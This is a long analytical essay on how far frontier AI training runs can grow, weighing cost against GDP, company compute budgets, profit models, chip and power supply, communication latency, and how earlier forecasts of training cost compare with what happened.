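GPT-6 Astra probably cost more. At 40% utilisation, its estimated 9.4e26 FLOP would take about 260 million Grace Blackwell chip-hours. At $2.63 an hour, the rent for a B200 before prices jumped in 2026, that comes to about $700 million, or 0.002% of US GDP. Building the cluster would cost much more. Vladimir Nesov, in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), puts a rack of 72 such chips at about $4 million with everything included, so a cluster of 100,000 chips would cost around $5.6 billion.

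If the cost of the largest run grew 3.5 times a year from $700 million, it would reach 1% of US GDP in about 2031 and all of US GDP in about 2035. According to Fortune (2024), Lennart Heim similarly warned in 2023 that the hardware for a single model could in theory cost more than US GDP by around the mid-2030s. Spending on the largest run therefore cannot keep growing at this rate for another decade, however useful the models become.

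### From company budgets to final runs

The two leading developers spend far more on compute than these run costs suggest. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That is triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Together the two companies are spending about $90 billion a year, or 0.3% of US GDP, not far below the Manhattan Project's peak share.

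Most of this money pays for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI divides OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 into about $5 billion for research and development and $1.8 billion for inference, or running finished models for customers. For Anthropic in 2025, it gives $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion respectively. The research money pays for the final runs that produce the companies' products, but also for testing new ideas, producing artificial training data and training models that the companies never release.

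Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of companies' research spending on compute goes to final training runs. For the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total research spending from stock-market filings. They estimated the FLOP used to train each released model and converted it to dollars using plausible ranges for utilisation and rental prices. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of research spending on compute at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai and 9.6% at OpenAI.

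OpenAI's 9.6% comes to about $480 million, or 7% of its total compute bill for 2024. That sum covers several models, but GPT-4.5 accounts for most of it. Epoch AI estimates that the GPT-4.5 run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives a cost of about $390 million.

The final run's share of FLOP is probably higher than these percentages, which are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations.

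Cotra's cap assumes that a whole project costs five times as much as its final run. Counting only compute, the ratio was about 4 at MiniMax, 8 at Z.ai and 10 at OpenAI. Staff costs raise it further. Cottier and colleagues found that research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the cost of developing four well-known models. Replacing that five with OpenAI's ratio would at least halve the cap. But a company's research budget pays for many projects at once, and a company that focused on a single model could spend a larger share of the money on the final run. If OpenAI put its entire 2026 compute budget into one run, the run would cost 0.16% of US GDP.

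### What the whole industry spends

Investment in AI chips and data centres passed 1% of US GDP some time ago. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected it to approach a rate of $1 trillion a year worldwide that year, about 3% of US GDP or almost 1% of world output. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts spending by the largest cloud companies alone at nearly $700 billion, about 2.3% of US GDP, including leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

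The industry as a whole is therefore investing a larger share of GDP than Apollo took, but a smaller share than British railways took. Dividing by US GDP overstates the industry's share somewhat, because some of the data centres and much of the chip production are in other countries.

A single developer has access to only a fraction of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most chips used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI companies and other uses, such as choosing which posts and ads people see.

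Continued growth in investment will depend more on borrowing. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Lenders have been willing so far. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI has since identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the company's expansion, much of it arranged before revenue took off. That debt equals only a sixth of 1% of US GDP, so it is weak evidence that anyone could borrow $300 billion for a single run.

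### How large a run would pay for itself

A company that wants to make money has a reason to stop well short of 1% of GDP, because beyond some point a larger run costs more than it earns back. Hao and Merrill (2026), in *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs*, model a single firm that trains a language model and sells its output. The firm chooses the number of parameters *n* (the model's adjustable numbers), the number of tokens of training data *d* (a token is a word or part of a word), and the number of tokens *t* that it sells. Three equations turn these choices into profit:

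- **Quality:** q = min(a·n^α, b·d^α), where α is about 0.3, and a and b measure how well the algorithms use parameters and data. Only the smaller term counts, so the firm has to increase both together.
- **Price per token:** p = ω·f(q) − δ·t. Customers pay more for a better model, and the price falls as the firm sells more tokens. The constants ω and δ set the strength of the two effects.
- **Cost:** (6nd + 2nt)/E dollars, where E is FLOP per dollar. The first term is the cost of training and the second is the cost of inference.

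Almost everything then depends on f, which describes how much more customers will pay for better quality. Hao and Merrill use f(q) = (1 − q^−γ)/γ. At γ = 0 this becomes a logarithm, so each doubling of quality adds the same amount to the price. At γ = −1 the price rises linearly with quality.

Hao and Merrill use these equations to derive upper limits on how fast the most profitable training budget can grow. They assume that FLOP per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of 3. They then put the limit on budget growth at a factor of 4.11 a year for γ = 0 and 7.59 for γ = −1, though their formula gives 8.6 for γ = −1. They conclude that the observed growth in training compute, a factor of 5 a year, is too fast if γ = 0, and that γ would have to be about −0.77 to justify it.

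The comparison is flawed because the limits apply to spending in dollars, while the figure of 5 is growth in FLOP. Training costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, which is within the limit even at γ = 0.

The limits are also loose, however, and Hao and Merrill expect that further work could tighten them. For a high-quality model, the equations have a simple approximate solution. With g = −γ, revenue minus inference costs grows in proportion to a^(2g)·n^(2αg), while the cost of training grows in proportion to n²/E. Profit is highest where a slightly larger model would add equally to both. At that point the training budget is proportional to:

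**E^(αg/(1−αg)) × a^(2g/(1−αg))**

The table compares the growth this gives with the looser limits.

| γ | Limit from Hao and Merrill's formulas | Growth from the approximate solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 times a year | almost none |
| −0.5 | 2.9 times a year | 2.0 times a year |
| −0.8 | 5.3 times a year | 3.5 times a year |
| −1 | 8.6 times a year | 5.5 times a year |

Increasing spending 3.5 times a year is most profitable at γ = −0.8, very close to the published −0.77. The effects of the mismatched units and the loose limits happen to cancel out. Hao and Merrill's main conclusion therefore still holds: the current growth in budgets maximises profit only if customers will pay almost in proportion to quality.

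In the approximate solution, the most profitable training budget equals αg times what the firm earns from the model after paying for inference. That share is 30% at γ = −1, and lower if customers care less about quality. At 30%, a $300 billion run would require a model that earns about $1 trillion after inference costs during its commercial life.

If the firm runs out of training data, the most profitable budget shrinks as hardware improves, because the largest useful run stays the same size and costs less each year.

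The model leaves out competition, which could raise or lower spending. A firm with rivals might train a larger AI model to avoid losing customers, but rivals also force down the price it can charge. The model also omits the cost of experiments, so it probably overstates how much a firm can afford to spend on the final run.

### Whether one run could take more than 1%

Hao and Merrill assume that γ is never below −1. They acknowledge that someone who expects AI to be far more transformative than earlier technologies might choose a lower value, so that the price rises faster than quality. The budget then grows very quickly, and once γ falls below about −3.3 the equations have no best run size, because every larger run earns back more than it costs and only the supply of money limits its size.

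Nobody has measured γ, but sales give some idea of what customers will pay. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. The totals are approximate, partly because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share.

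A company would need $2.5 trillion in sales to earn $1 trillion after inference costs, at the 40% gross margin that The Information reported for Anthropic in 2025. If the two companies' combined revenue kept tripling every year, it would reach that level in mid-2029. One company would need longer, unless it sold the same model for several years. A commercial run costing 1% of GDP is therefore conceivable within a decade, but it would require growth that no company of this size has sustained. You and Bye point out that tripling every year would make AI revenue as large as today's world economy in about six years, and they don't consider that a reasonable forecast.

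A government could fund a run without expecting any revenue from it. Apollo is evidence that rivalry alone can justify spending close to 1% of GDP, and wartime budgets show that a state can raise far more. This is the best argument for allowing several per cent, but it has two weaknesses. First, neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo took more than about 1% of GDP in a year, despite a world war and the race against the Soviet Union. Second, a project has to pay for more than its final run. Even if half the money went into the run, a share well above those at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, a run costing 3% of GDP would need a project costing 6%, more than seven times NASA's peak share of GDP.

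For a company or a peacetime government, 1% of US GDP is a generous cap. A bound that also has to hold during an arms race could reasonably use 5%, which raises the compute limit by 0.7 orders of magnitude. The profit argument suggests that companies will spend much less than either, but its estimate depends too heavily on γ to serve as an upper bound.

### Growth after budgets stop rising

Growth in compute slows sharply once spending reaches its cap, whatever that cap is. To estimate the slowdown, Nesov starts with the growth of training clusters. GPT-4's cluster in 2022 had about 24,000 A100s and a peak speed of 7.2e18 FLOP/s. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, or about 1.1e21 FLOP/s. That is an increase of roughly 160 times in four years, or 3.55 times a year.

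Most of this came from larger budgets, and only a small part came from compute per dollar, which Nesov estimates grows 1.4 times a year. A leading training system cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and Nesov expected the Abilene system to cost $22 billion to $28 billion. At the same pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. The 2028 system would cost about 0.45% of today's US GDP, close to the Manhattan Project's peak share, and the 2030 system would cost about 2.5%, three times NASA's peak share. Nesov considers the 2028 system barely plausible and the 2030 system out of reach unless AI has become much more capable by then.

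If budgets level off at $140 billion, compute grows only as fast as FLOP per dollar, at 1.4 times a year. Training systems would have become about 2,000 times faster from 2022 to 2028. At that rate, with budgets flat, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

Nesov's starting rate may be too high for actual runs. The 100,000 or so chips that trained Astra had a combined peak of about 2.5e20 FLOP/s, less than a quarter of the speed planned for Abilene. That is growth of about 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's cluster. At that rate, the contrast with 1.4 times a year is smaller, and developers have more room before they reach the cap.

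Budgets might also keep rising slowly after the rapid growth ends. If they grew 10% a year, compute would grow about 1.54 times a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would take between 17 and 18 years instead of 22. Lower profit margins for chip designers would give a one-time gain, which Nesov estimates at less than three years of progress at 1.4 times a year.

Epoch AI also expects a slowdown, because OpenAI and Anthropic can grow faster than the industry only while they take a larger share of the world's chips. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's total triples, a combined share of 20% becomes about 80% within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. Keeping up fourfold growth would then mean more than doubling the industry's investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI thinks would be feasible only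 if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

The slowdown would be gradual at first, because old chips remain useful. A company that spends the same amount every year still adds to its stock of chips until it has to retire as many as it buys. Nesov has since described a similar slowdown in model size, in which each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before. By this rough estimate, the largest practical models had 2 trillion parameters in 2025 and 20 trillion in 2026, and will have 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032.

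## Limits on turning money into a single run

Multiplying a budget by FLOP per dollar assumes that a large sum buys one large computation as easily as many small ones. Several engineering studies have tested this assumption. A run has to finish before newer hardware and algorithms overtake it, enough chips and power have to be available, and the chips have to exchange data fast enough to work on the same model.

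### How long a run can last

A longer run needs fewer chips for the same total, so it gets more FLOP from each dollar of upfront cost. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, work out when this stops being worthwhile. Suppose a developer wants the most compute by a deadline T and has to choose a starting date S. The chips available at S perform H(S) FLOP per dollar per year, and H grows at a continuous rate g:

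**FLOP per dollar by the deadline = H₀·e^(gS) × (T − S)**

Waiting raises the first factor, because later chips are better, and lowers the second, because less time remains. The product is largest where its derivative with respect to S is zero, which gives:

**T − S = 1/g**

Suppose chips improve by 32% a year (g = 0.28). A developer with five years left who waits one year gets 1.32 times the speed for four fifths of the time, or 6% more compute. With two years left, waiting a year loses a third of the compute. Further waiting stops adding compute once 3.6 years are left.

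Better algorithms and bigger budgets add to g and shorten the best run:

| What improves over time | Best run length |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budgets | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budgets | 6.5 months |
| All three, with new chips added during the run | 10.2 months |

Sevilla and colleagues added the last case in May 2026. A developer who can add chips during the run has no reason to wait for a bigger budget, but may still be stuck with the algorithms chosen at the start.

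This is an economic argument, so a developer could still choose a longer run and accept a worse result. It is also simplified, because new chips arrive in generations and owners can use their chips for other work after the run, which weakens the case for waiting. Developers who rent chips have a reason to wait even longer, then train briefly on a very large number of them just before the deadline.

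Epoch AI's updated 2025 estimate of the best length for a training run is 8.6 months, with a confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. It assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold. Among 38 leading language models released since 2020, run length grew about 1.4-fold a year, a trend that would reach the limit in about May 2027. Longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth could slow then unless developers add chips faster.

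That trend implies runs of seven or eight months by late 2026. GPT-6 Astra's run was probably shorter, since its reported cluster would reach the run's estimated compute in about 109 days at 40% utilisation.

A training run lasting 8.6 months instead of 100 days would get 2.6 times as much compute per dollar of upfront cost. This would raise the bound for a cluster costing 1% of US GDP from 2e28 to about 5e28 FLOP.

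### Power, chips and data up to 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI asked how large a run the physical supply of inputs would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Supply for one run | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
| Power across several US regions | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
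| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency (delays in processing and communication) | – | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

Epoch AI's overall estimate was 2e29 FLOP, the same figure Berg and Ho later reached for a national project. Epoch AI expected power to run short first, then chips.

The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model that Meta trained with 27 megawatts. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI also projected 90 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity in 2030, including 30 for AI. If the largest company had a third of the AI capacity and used 80% of its share for training, one run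 could draw about 8 gigawatts.

Epoch AI assumed that chip output would grow by 30% to 100% a year, limited by advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory rather than by silicon wafers. Its data estimate relies on the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that training uses compute best with about 20 tokens of data per parameter. The public web holds roughly 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a run of 8e28 FLOP. Images and video raise the limit. The estimated range excludes text written by AI models, which might remove the limit but would roughly double the compute a run needs.

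Two years later, the power and chip projections look low. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put its computing equipment at about 946 megawatts in September. That is close to the bottom of the range projected for a single campus, more than three years early. With 1.5 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, the site could perform about 1.4e28 FLOP in 8.6 months.

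Chip supply has also grown quickly. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at 1.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents in early 2024. By December 2025 it was 15.7 million, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), which means it grew 2.1 to 3.2 times a year. The 2024 assumptions, which include chips getting 44% faster each year, imply that the computing power of each year's output grows 1.9 to 2.9 times a year. The comparison is loose because one range describes a stock and the other yearly output. The 2026 shortage of high-bandwidth memory fits the 2024 diagnosis and could slow growth.

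The assumption about the share of chips one run can use has held up worst. Epoch AI's central figure was 26% of the world's stock, but Astra's 100,000 chips were only about 1.6% of the stock at the end of 2025. Serving customers may also leave less than the assumed 80% of a company's chips for training. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

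### Starting from chips instead of money

The same bound can be built without any prices:

**compute = working chip area × FLOP/s per unit of area × share used by the run × length of the run**

At the end of 2025, the first two factors came to 15.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 6e21 FLOP/s at 40% utilisation. A single run using every AI chip in the world would have performed 5.4e28 FLOP in 100 days, or 1.4e29 FLOP in 8.6 months.

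These totals are below the money formula's amortised bounds of 3e29 FLOP for 1% of US GDP and 1.2e32 FLOP for a year of world GDP. A buyer who tried to spend that much at once would mostly have driven up the price. For the next few years, the supply formula therefore gives the tighter limit at very large budgets.

Some sources of growth will run out. The share used by one run could rise about sixtyfold from Astra's level before it reaches 100%, and run length can perhaps double or triple. Chip area can grow quickly while AI takes factory capacity from phones and other products. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that H100s would use only about 5% of Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's capacity on the relevant production process. Giving AI all of TSMC's most advanced capacity until 2030 would allow runs of 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP.

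After that, more chips would require more factories, and TSMC's total wafer capacity grew by only 8% a year from 2014 to 2023. If advanced capacity grew 15% a year and speed per unit of area rose 30% a year, compute would grow about 1.5 times a year. Nesov's price-based estimate, which assumes flat budgets, is 1.4 times a year, so the two methods give roughly the same long-run growth rate.

Nvidia's profit margin and temporary jumps in rents don't affect the supply formula. But the formula doesn't show whether anyone would pay for the run, so a bound needs both calculations and should use the lower result.

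In China today, supply matters more than money. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

### Moving data within and between chips

Training consists mostly of multiplying large matrices. Developers can spread this work over many chips by giving each chip different training examples (data parallelism), a slice of each matrix (tensor parallelism), some of the model's layers (pipeline parallelism), or some of its specialised sub-networks (expert parallelism). As they use more chips, each chip does a smaller piece of the work and the chips have to communicate more.

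Splitting work into small pieces wastes time even inside one chip. An H100 can perform about 600 8-bit operations in the time it takes to move one byte to or from its main memory. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 3n² bytes, so larger matrices involve more arithmetic per byte. Below about 900 rows, the H100 spends part of its time waiting for data. Traffic between chips causes similar delays, especially between servers, where the links are slower.

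Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, simulated these delays for runs of up to three months. For each size of run, their program searched for the fastest way to divide the work. With H100s, utilisation fell below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once runs exceeded 2e28 FLOP. For sparse models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token, the threshold was 7e28 FLOP.

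With the older A100s, utilisation held up in slightly larger runs, up to 3e28 FLOP. The H100 system does arithmetic about three times as fast, but its memory and network are only about twice as fast, so its processors start waiting for data at a smaller scale. Newer chips won't necessarily raise this threshold if memory bandwidth keeps growing more slowly than peak arithmetic speed.

Past the threshold, each dollar buys less compute because utilisation falls roughly with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. With the cube root, for example, eight times as many chips do only four times as much work.

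The simulation assumes that chips never fail, and its results are sensitive to guesses about the shape of future models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their simplified formulas accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

### Batch size and the latency limit

Adding chips eventually stops helping because some parts of training have to happen in sequence. A model processes a batch of examples and adjusts its parameters before starting the next batch. Within each batch, the data passes through the layers in order.

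Larger batches mean fewer steps, but only up to a point. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the best direction in which to adjust the model, and more examples reduce the noise. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation by McCandlish and colleagues from 2018:

**improvement per step = maximum improvement ÷ (1 + b_noise/b)**

Here b is the batch size and b_noise is the critical batch size. At the critical size, a step makes half of the maximum progress. A step with a batch ten times as large makes 91% of the maximum, so it uses ten times as much compute for less than twice the progress.

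With a limit on batch size, the largest possible run follows from the time each step takes:

1. Each matrix multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, counting delays in the chip and the network. A model with 100 layers, in their simplified design, needs 400 in sequence per step, or 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months therefore allow about 2.2 billion steps.
3. At 4 million tokens per batch, the model sees 8.8e15 tokens.
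4. By the Chinchilla rule, that is enough data for 440 trillion parameters.
5. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, for a total of about 2e31 FLOP.

At those settings, a training run cannot exceed this limit no matter how many chips it uses. The limit is about 20,000 times Astra's estimated compute, and Cotra's path reaches it in about 2042.

Faster links between chips would raise both the latency limit and the point at which utilisation starts to fall. The table gives the second for H100s:

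| Hardware | Utilisation starts to fall at |
|---|---|
| Standard H100 servers | 2e28 FLOP |
| All delays cut tenfold | 1e29 FLOP |
| Fastest links between all chips, not only within a server | 4e29 FLOP |
| Both improvements | 5e31 FLOP |
| Both, with unlimited network bandwidth | 9e31 FLOP |

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph conclude that better interconnects would allow at most two more orders of magnitude of compute. That figure comes from the latency formula, in which a tenfold cut in delays raises compute a hundredfold. In their simulations, the gain is more than three orders of magnitude, because faster links also remove the bandwidth problem that starts at 2e28 FLOP. The larger gain is safer to use for an upper bound. Hardware has already improved a little in this way, from H100 servers that link 8 chips at full speed to the racks that trained Astra, which link 72.

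### Ways around the limits

Spreading a run over many data centres avoids the need for one very large power supply. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* (2025) outlines a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. It would perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days. Each site would work on its part of a batch for about 4.8 seconds, and the sites would then take 0.22 seconds to combine their results. The network would cost about $410 million, compared with about $240 billion for the data centres and servers.

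The plan depends on a batch of 1.1 billion tokens. Epoch AI extrapolates this figure from Bergsma and colleagues (2025), who found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of data. The largest batch used for DeepSeek-V3 was 63 million tokens. With batches that small, each would take only 0.27 seconds to process, and combining the results would take almost as long again. More fibre could shorten the exchange, but not below the 0.024 seconds light takes to cross the network.

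Companies already split training across sites on a smaller scale. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes the analyst Dylan Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres. The power available at a single campus is therefore a weak limit on the size of a run.

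By the end of 2025, the largest training runs over the ordinary internet had used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. Computers in such runs can work independently for up to 500 steps between exchanges of data, but the model then learns less from the same compute. Epoch AI estimates that 10,000 separate participants would need about six times as many FLOP as one data centre to get the same result.

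**Longer runs.** The latency limit rises with the square of the run's length, because more steps allow both more data and a larger model. Extending a run from three months to nine raises the limit ninefold, to about 2e32 FLOP. Runs longer than nine months conflict with the reasons for finishing early.

The latency limit also rises with the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers. Wide models with few layers would help, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found little research on how much performance they lose. Larger batches look more promising. If the critical batch size grows with about the cube root of compute, as researchers at DeepSeek reported in 2024, utilisation stays high up to 3e33 FLOP instead of 2e28. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph considered that rather optimistic. The 2025 result from Bergsma and colleagues makes it more plausible, although nobody has tested it near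 that scale.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. The attempts don't depend on one another, so chips far apart can produce them and send back only the results. The chips can even use a version of the model that is a few updates old. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 Prime Intellect project with more than 800 participating computers, producing attempts took four times as much compute as updating the model.

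At that ratio, only a fifth of a run's compute needs fast connections, so the whole run could be about five times the communication limit. But INTELLECT-2 trained a fairly small model, and the ratio may differ at the frontier. Generating attempts also yields fewer FLOP per dollar, because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

### Which limits could last for a century

Given enough time, money can remove the shortages of power and chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that building a gas or solar plant takes under two years, connecting a new plant to the US grid takes about five, and building a long transmission line takes about ten. It expected power for a cluster to cost about 40% as much as the chips in 2030. These shortages are a reason to lower an upper bound for 2030 or 2035, but not one for 2100.

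Slower progress would raise the limit on run length. If hardware improved by 10% a year and algorithms did not improve, the best run would last more than ten years, longer than most chips stay in use.

The need to work in sequence is harder to escape, because signals can't travel faster than light. The tenfold cut in latency leaves 0.9 microseconds per matrix multiplication, and light travels only about 180 metres through fibre in that time. Chips that share a layer would have to sit closer together than that, though the rest of the cluster could be further away.

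With that latency and a nine-month run, the limit is about 2e34 FLOP. Conventional chips using 1% of the world's energy in 2100 could do a similar amount, between 5e33 and 8e34 FLOP. To reach Cotra's 2.4e36, developers would also need to raise the ratio of tokens per batch to layers about elevenfold. The limit for 2100 therefore depends more on progress in training algorithms than on spending on networks.

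## Forecasts of cost and price compared with what happened

Forecasts of the cost of large training runs go back to at least 2018, so there are now several years of results to check them against. Forecasters who extended the steepest recent trend greatly overestimated growth, and most who assumed growth would soon slow underestimated it.

### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from 2017. That is a doubling every 3.4 months, or about 11.5-fold a year. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years, because the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware.

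Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when the money would run out:

1. Compute for the largest run was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computation took 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold. The cost of the largest run would therefore grow tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.
2. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, including earlier experiments.
3. The US government might spend up to 1% of GDP on one run, then about $200 billion. Costs would reach that level in five or six years.

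Carey expected costs to reach a private company's limit sooner than a government's, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. He put the company's limit at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper would give a government another three or four years. The trend could therefore last 3.5 to 10 years at most. Carey's formula contains a small error, and correcting it makes the dates a few months earlier.

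Lohn and Musser (2022) also projected the cost of the largest training run in *AI and Compute*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They used the rental price of Google's TPUs, $450 per petaflop/s-day, or about 1.9e17 FLOP per dollar. At that price, GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have cost about $1.65 million to train. If training compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the largest run would cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021 and more than US GDP by June 2026.

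The cost of a training run would pass US GDP in November 2026 if FLOP per dollar doubled every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two years. The faster doubling delays the date by only six months because it raises FLOP per dollar by about 40% a year, which makes little difference when compute grows more than tenfold a year.

Both studies used the dates to show that the trend had to break, not to predict that anyone would spend a year of US GDP on a model. Lohn and Musser thought it might already have broken, and they were right. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, the compute of the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings between 2015 and 2018. Staying on the trend would have taken a run about 100 times the size of GPT-3, costing $200 million to $1.5 billion.

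The trend therefore broke at budgets of a few million dollars, long before anyone reached the limits Carey had calculated. Companies could have paid for larger runs but had little reason to. The initial estimate of growth was also too high, partly because AlphaGo Zero was unusually large for its time. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends*, which draws on more models, gives a doubling time of six months since the start of deep learning.

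By June 2026, the 3.4-month doubling trend would have reached about 5e30 FLOP. The largest known run by then, Grok 4, had used about a ten-thousandth of that. According to Carey, Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a US House committee in 2018 that the trend would continue for five years with existing hardware technology. That would have meant a run of about 2e28 FLOP in 2023, roughly a thousand times as much as GPT-4 used.

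Growth then continued at a slower rate for much longer than Lohn and Musser's paper suggested. Lohn and Musser expected progress to depend increasingly on better algorithms and hardware design, and advised governments to invest in researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on computing. But between GPT-3 and GPT-6 Astra, the compute of the largest run grew about 3,000-fold in just over six years, or 3.6 times a year. Their argument that spending could not keep growing so fast was sound, but it did not imply any particular rate at which growth would settle.

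### A forecast that allowed for slower growth

Ben Cottier made a more cautious forecast for Epoch AI in January 2023. Cottier estimated the cost of 124 training runs from 2009 to 2022 and found that costs grew by a factor of about 3.1 a year. The growth factor was about 1.6 a year among 25 unusually large runs since late 2015, with a 90% interval of roughly 1.3 to 2.5.

Cottier then estimated when a training run would cost $233 billion, or 1% of US GDP in 2021. Extending the faster trend from Google's Minerva, the most expensive model in the data at $3.27 million, gives 2032. Cottier's best guess was 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. This guess assumes that a run costs $380 million in 2025 and that the cost then grows 1.6 times a year. Cottier chose both numbers partly by judgement, to allow for a slowdown and for biases in the cost data.

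Cottier's forecast of $380 million, with a 90% interval of $55 million to $1.5 billion, was close to Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for Grok 4 (July 2025). Extending the trend from Minerva would have given only about $100 million for that month. Minerva was a poor starting point because GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in the same year but had not yet released, cost more than ten times as much.

Cottier's growth rate is harder to judge. The record cost grew 2.9 times a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, well above the forecast. If GPT-6 Astra cost about $700 million, the record then grew much more slowly and is now within the forecast range. Cottier's growth rate gives $660 million to $830 million for September 2026, depending on whether the forecast starts in the middle or at the beginning of 2025. But the Astra figure is a rough calculation, and a developer may have trained a more expensive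 model without disclosing it.

A cost of $700 million that grows by a factor of 1.6 each year would reach $233 billion in 2039. At Epoch AI's growth factor of 3.5, it would get there in 2031, before Cottier's interval begins.

### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The superforecasters' medians that Hadshar converted into Cotra's terms came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Besides superforecasters, its 169 participants included 89 experts on catastrophic risks. All participants worked in teams, exchanged written arguments and could revise their answers. Too few AI specialists answered the questions on computing for their answers to be analyzed separately.

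In the superforecasters' projection, the cost of the most expensive run starts at $35 million in 2024 and doubles every 8.4 years, growing about 9% a year. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives the experts' median forecast for 2024 as $60 million.

These forecasts soon proved too low. GPT-4 had probably cost more than $35 million before the tournament closed, although the forecasters could not have known this. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained largely in 2024, cost about $390 million. That is eleven times the superforecasters' median for that year and more than the $300 million their path gives for 2050. A comment on Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* gives their 95th percentile for 2030 as $250 million, so GPT-4.5 had already exceeded the range they considered likely for 2030.

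According to Hadshar, teams with low forecasts wrote that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years, that large companies were cutting costs, and that a shortage of text would keep language models small. They also argued that spending could not keep growing at its recent rate, and one team cited a post on AI Impacts, the site that had published Carey's analysis. Even if spending could not keep growing that fast, this only limits how long fast growth can last and doesn't imply that growth would drop to 9% a year starting the next year.

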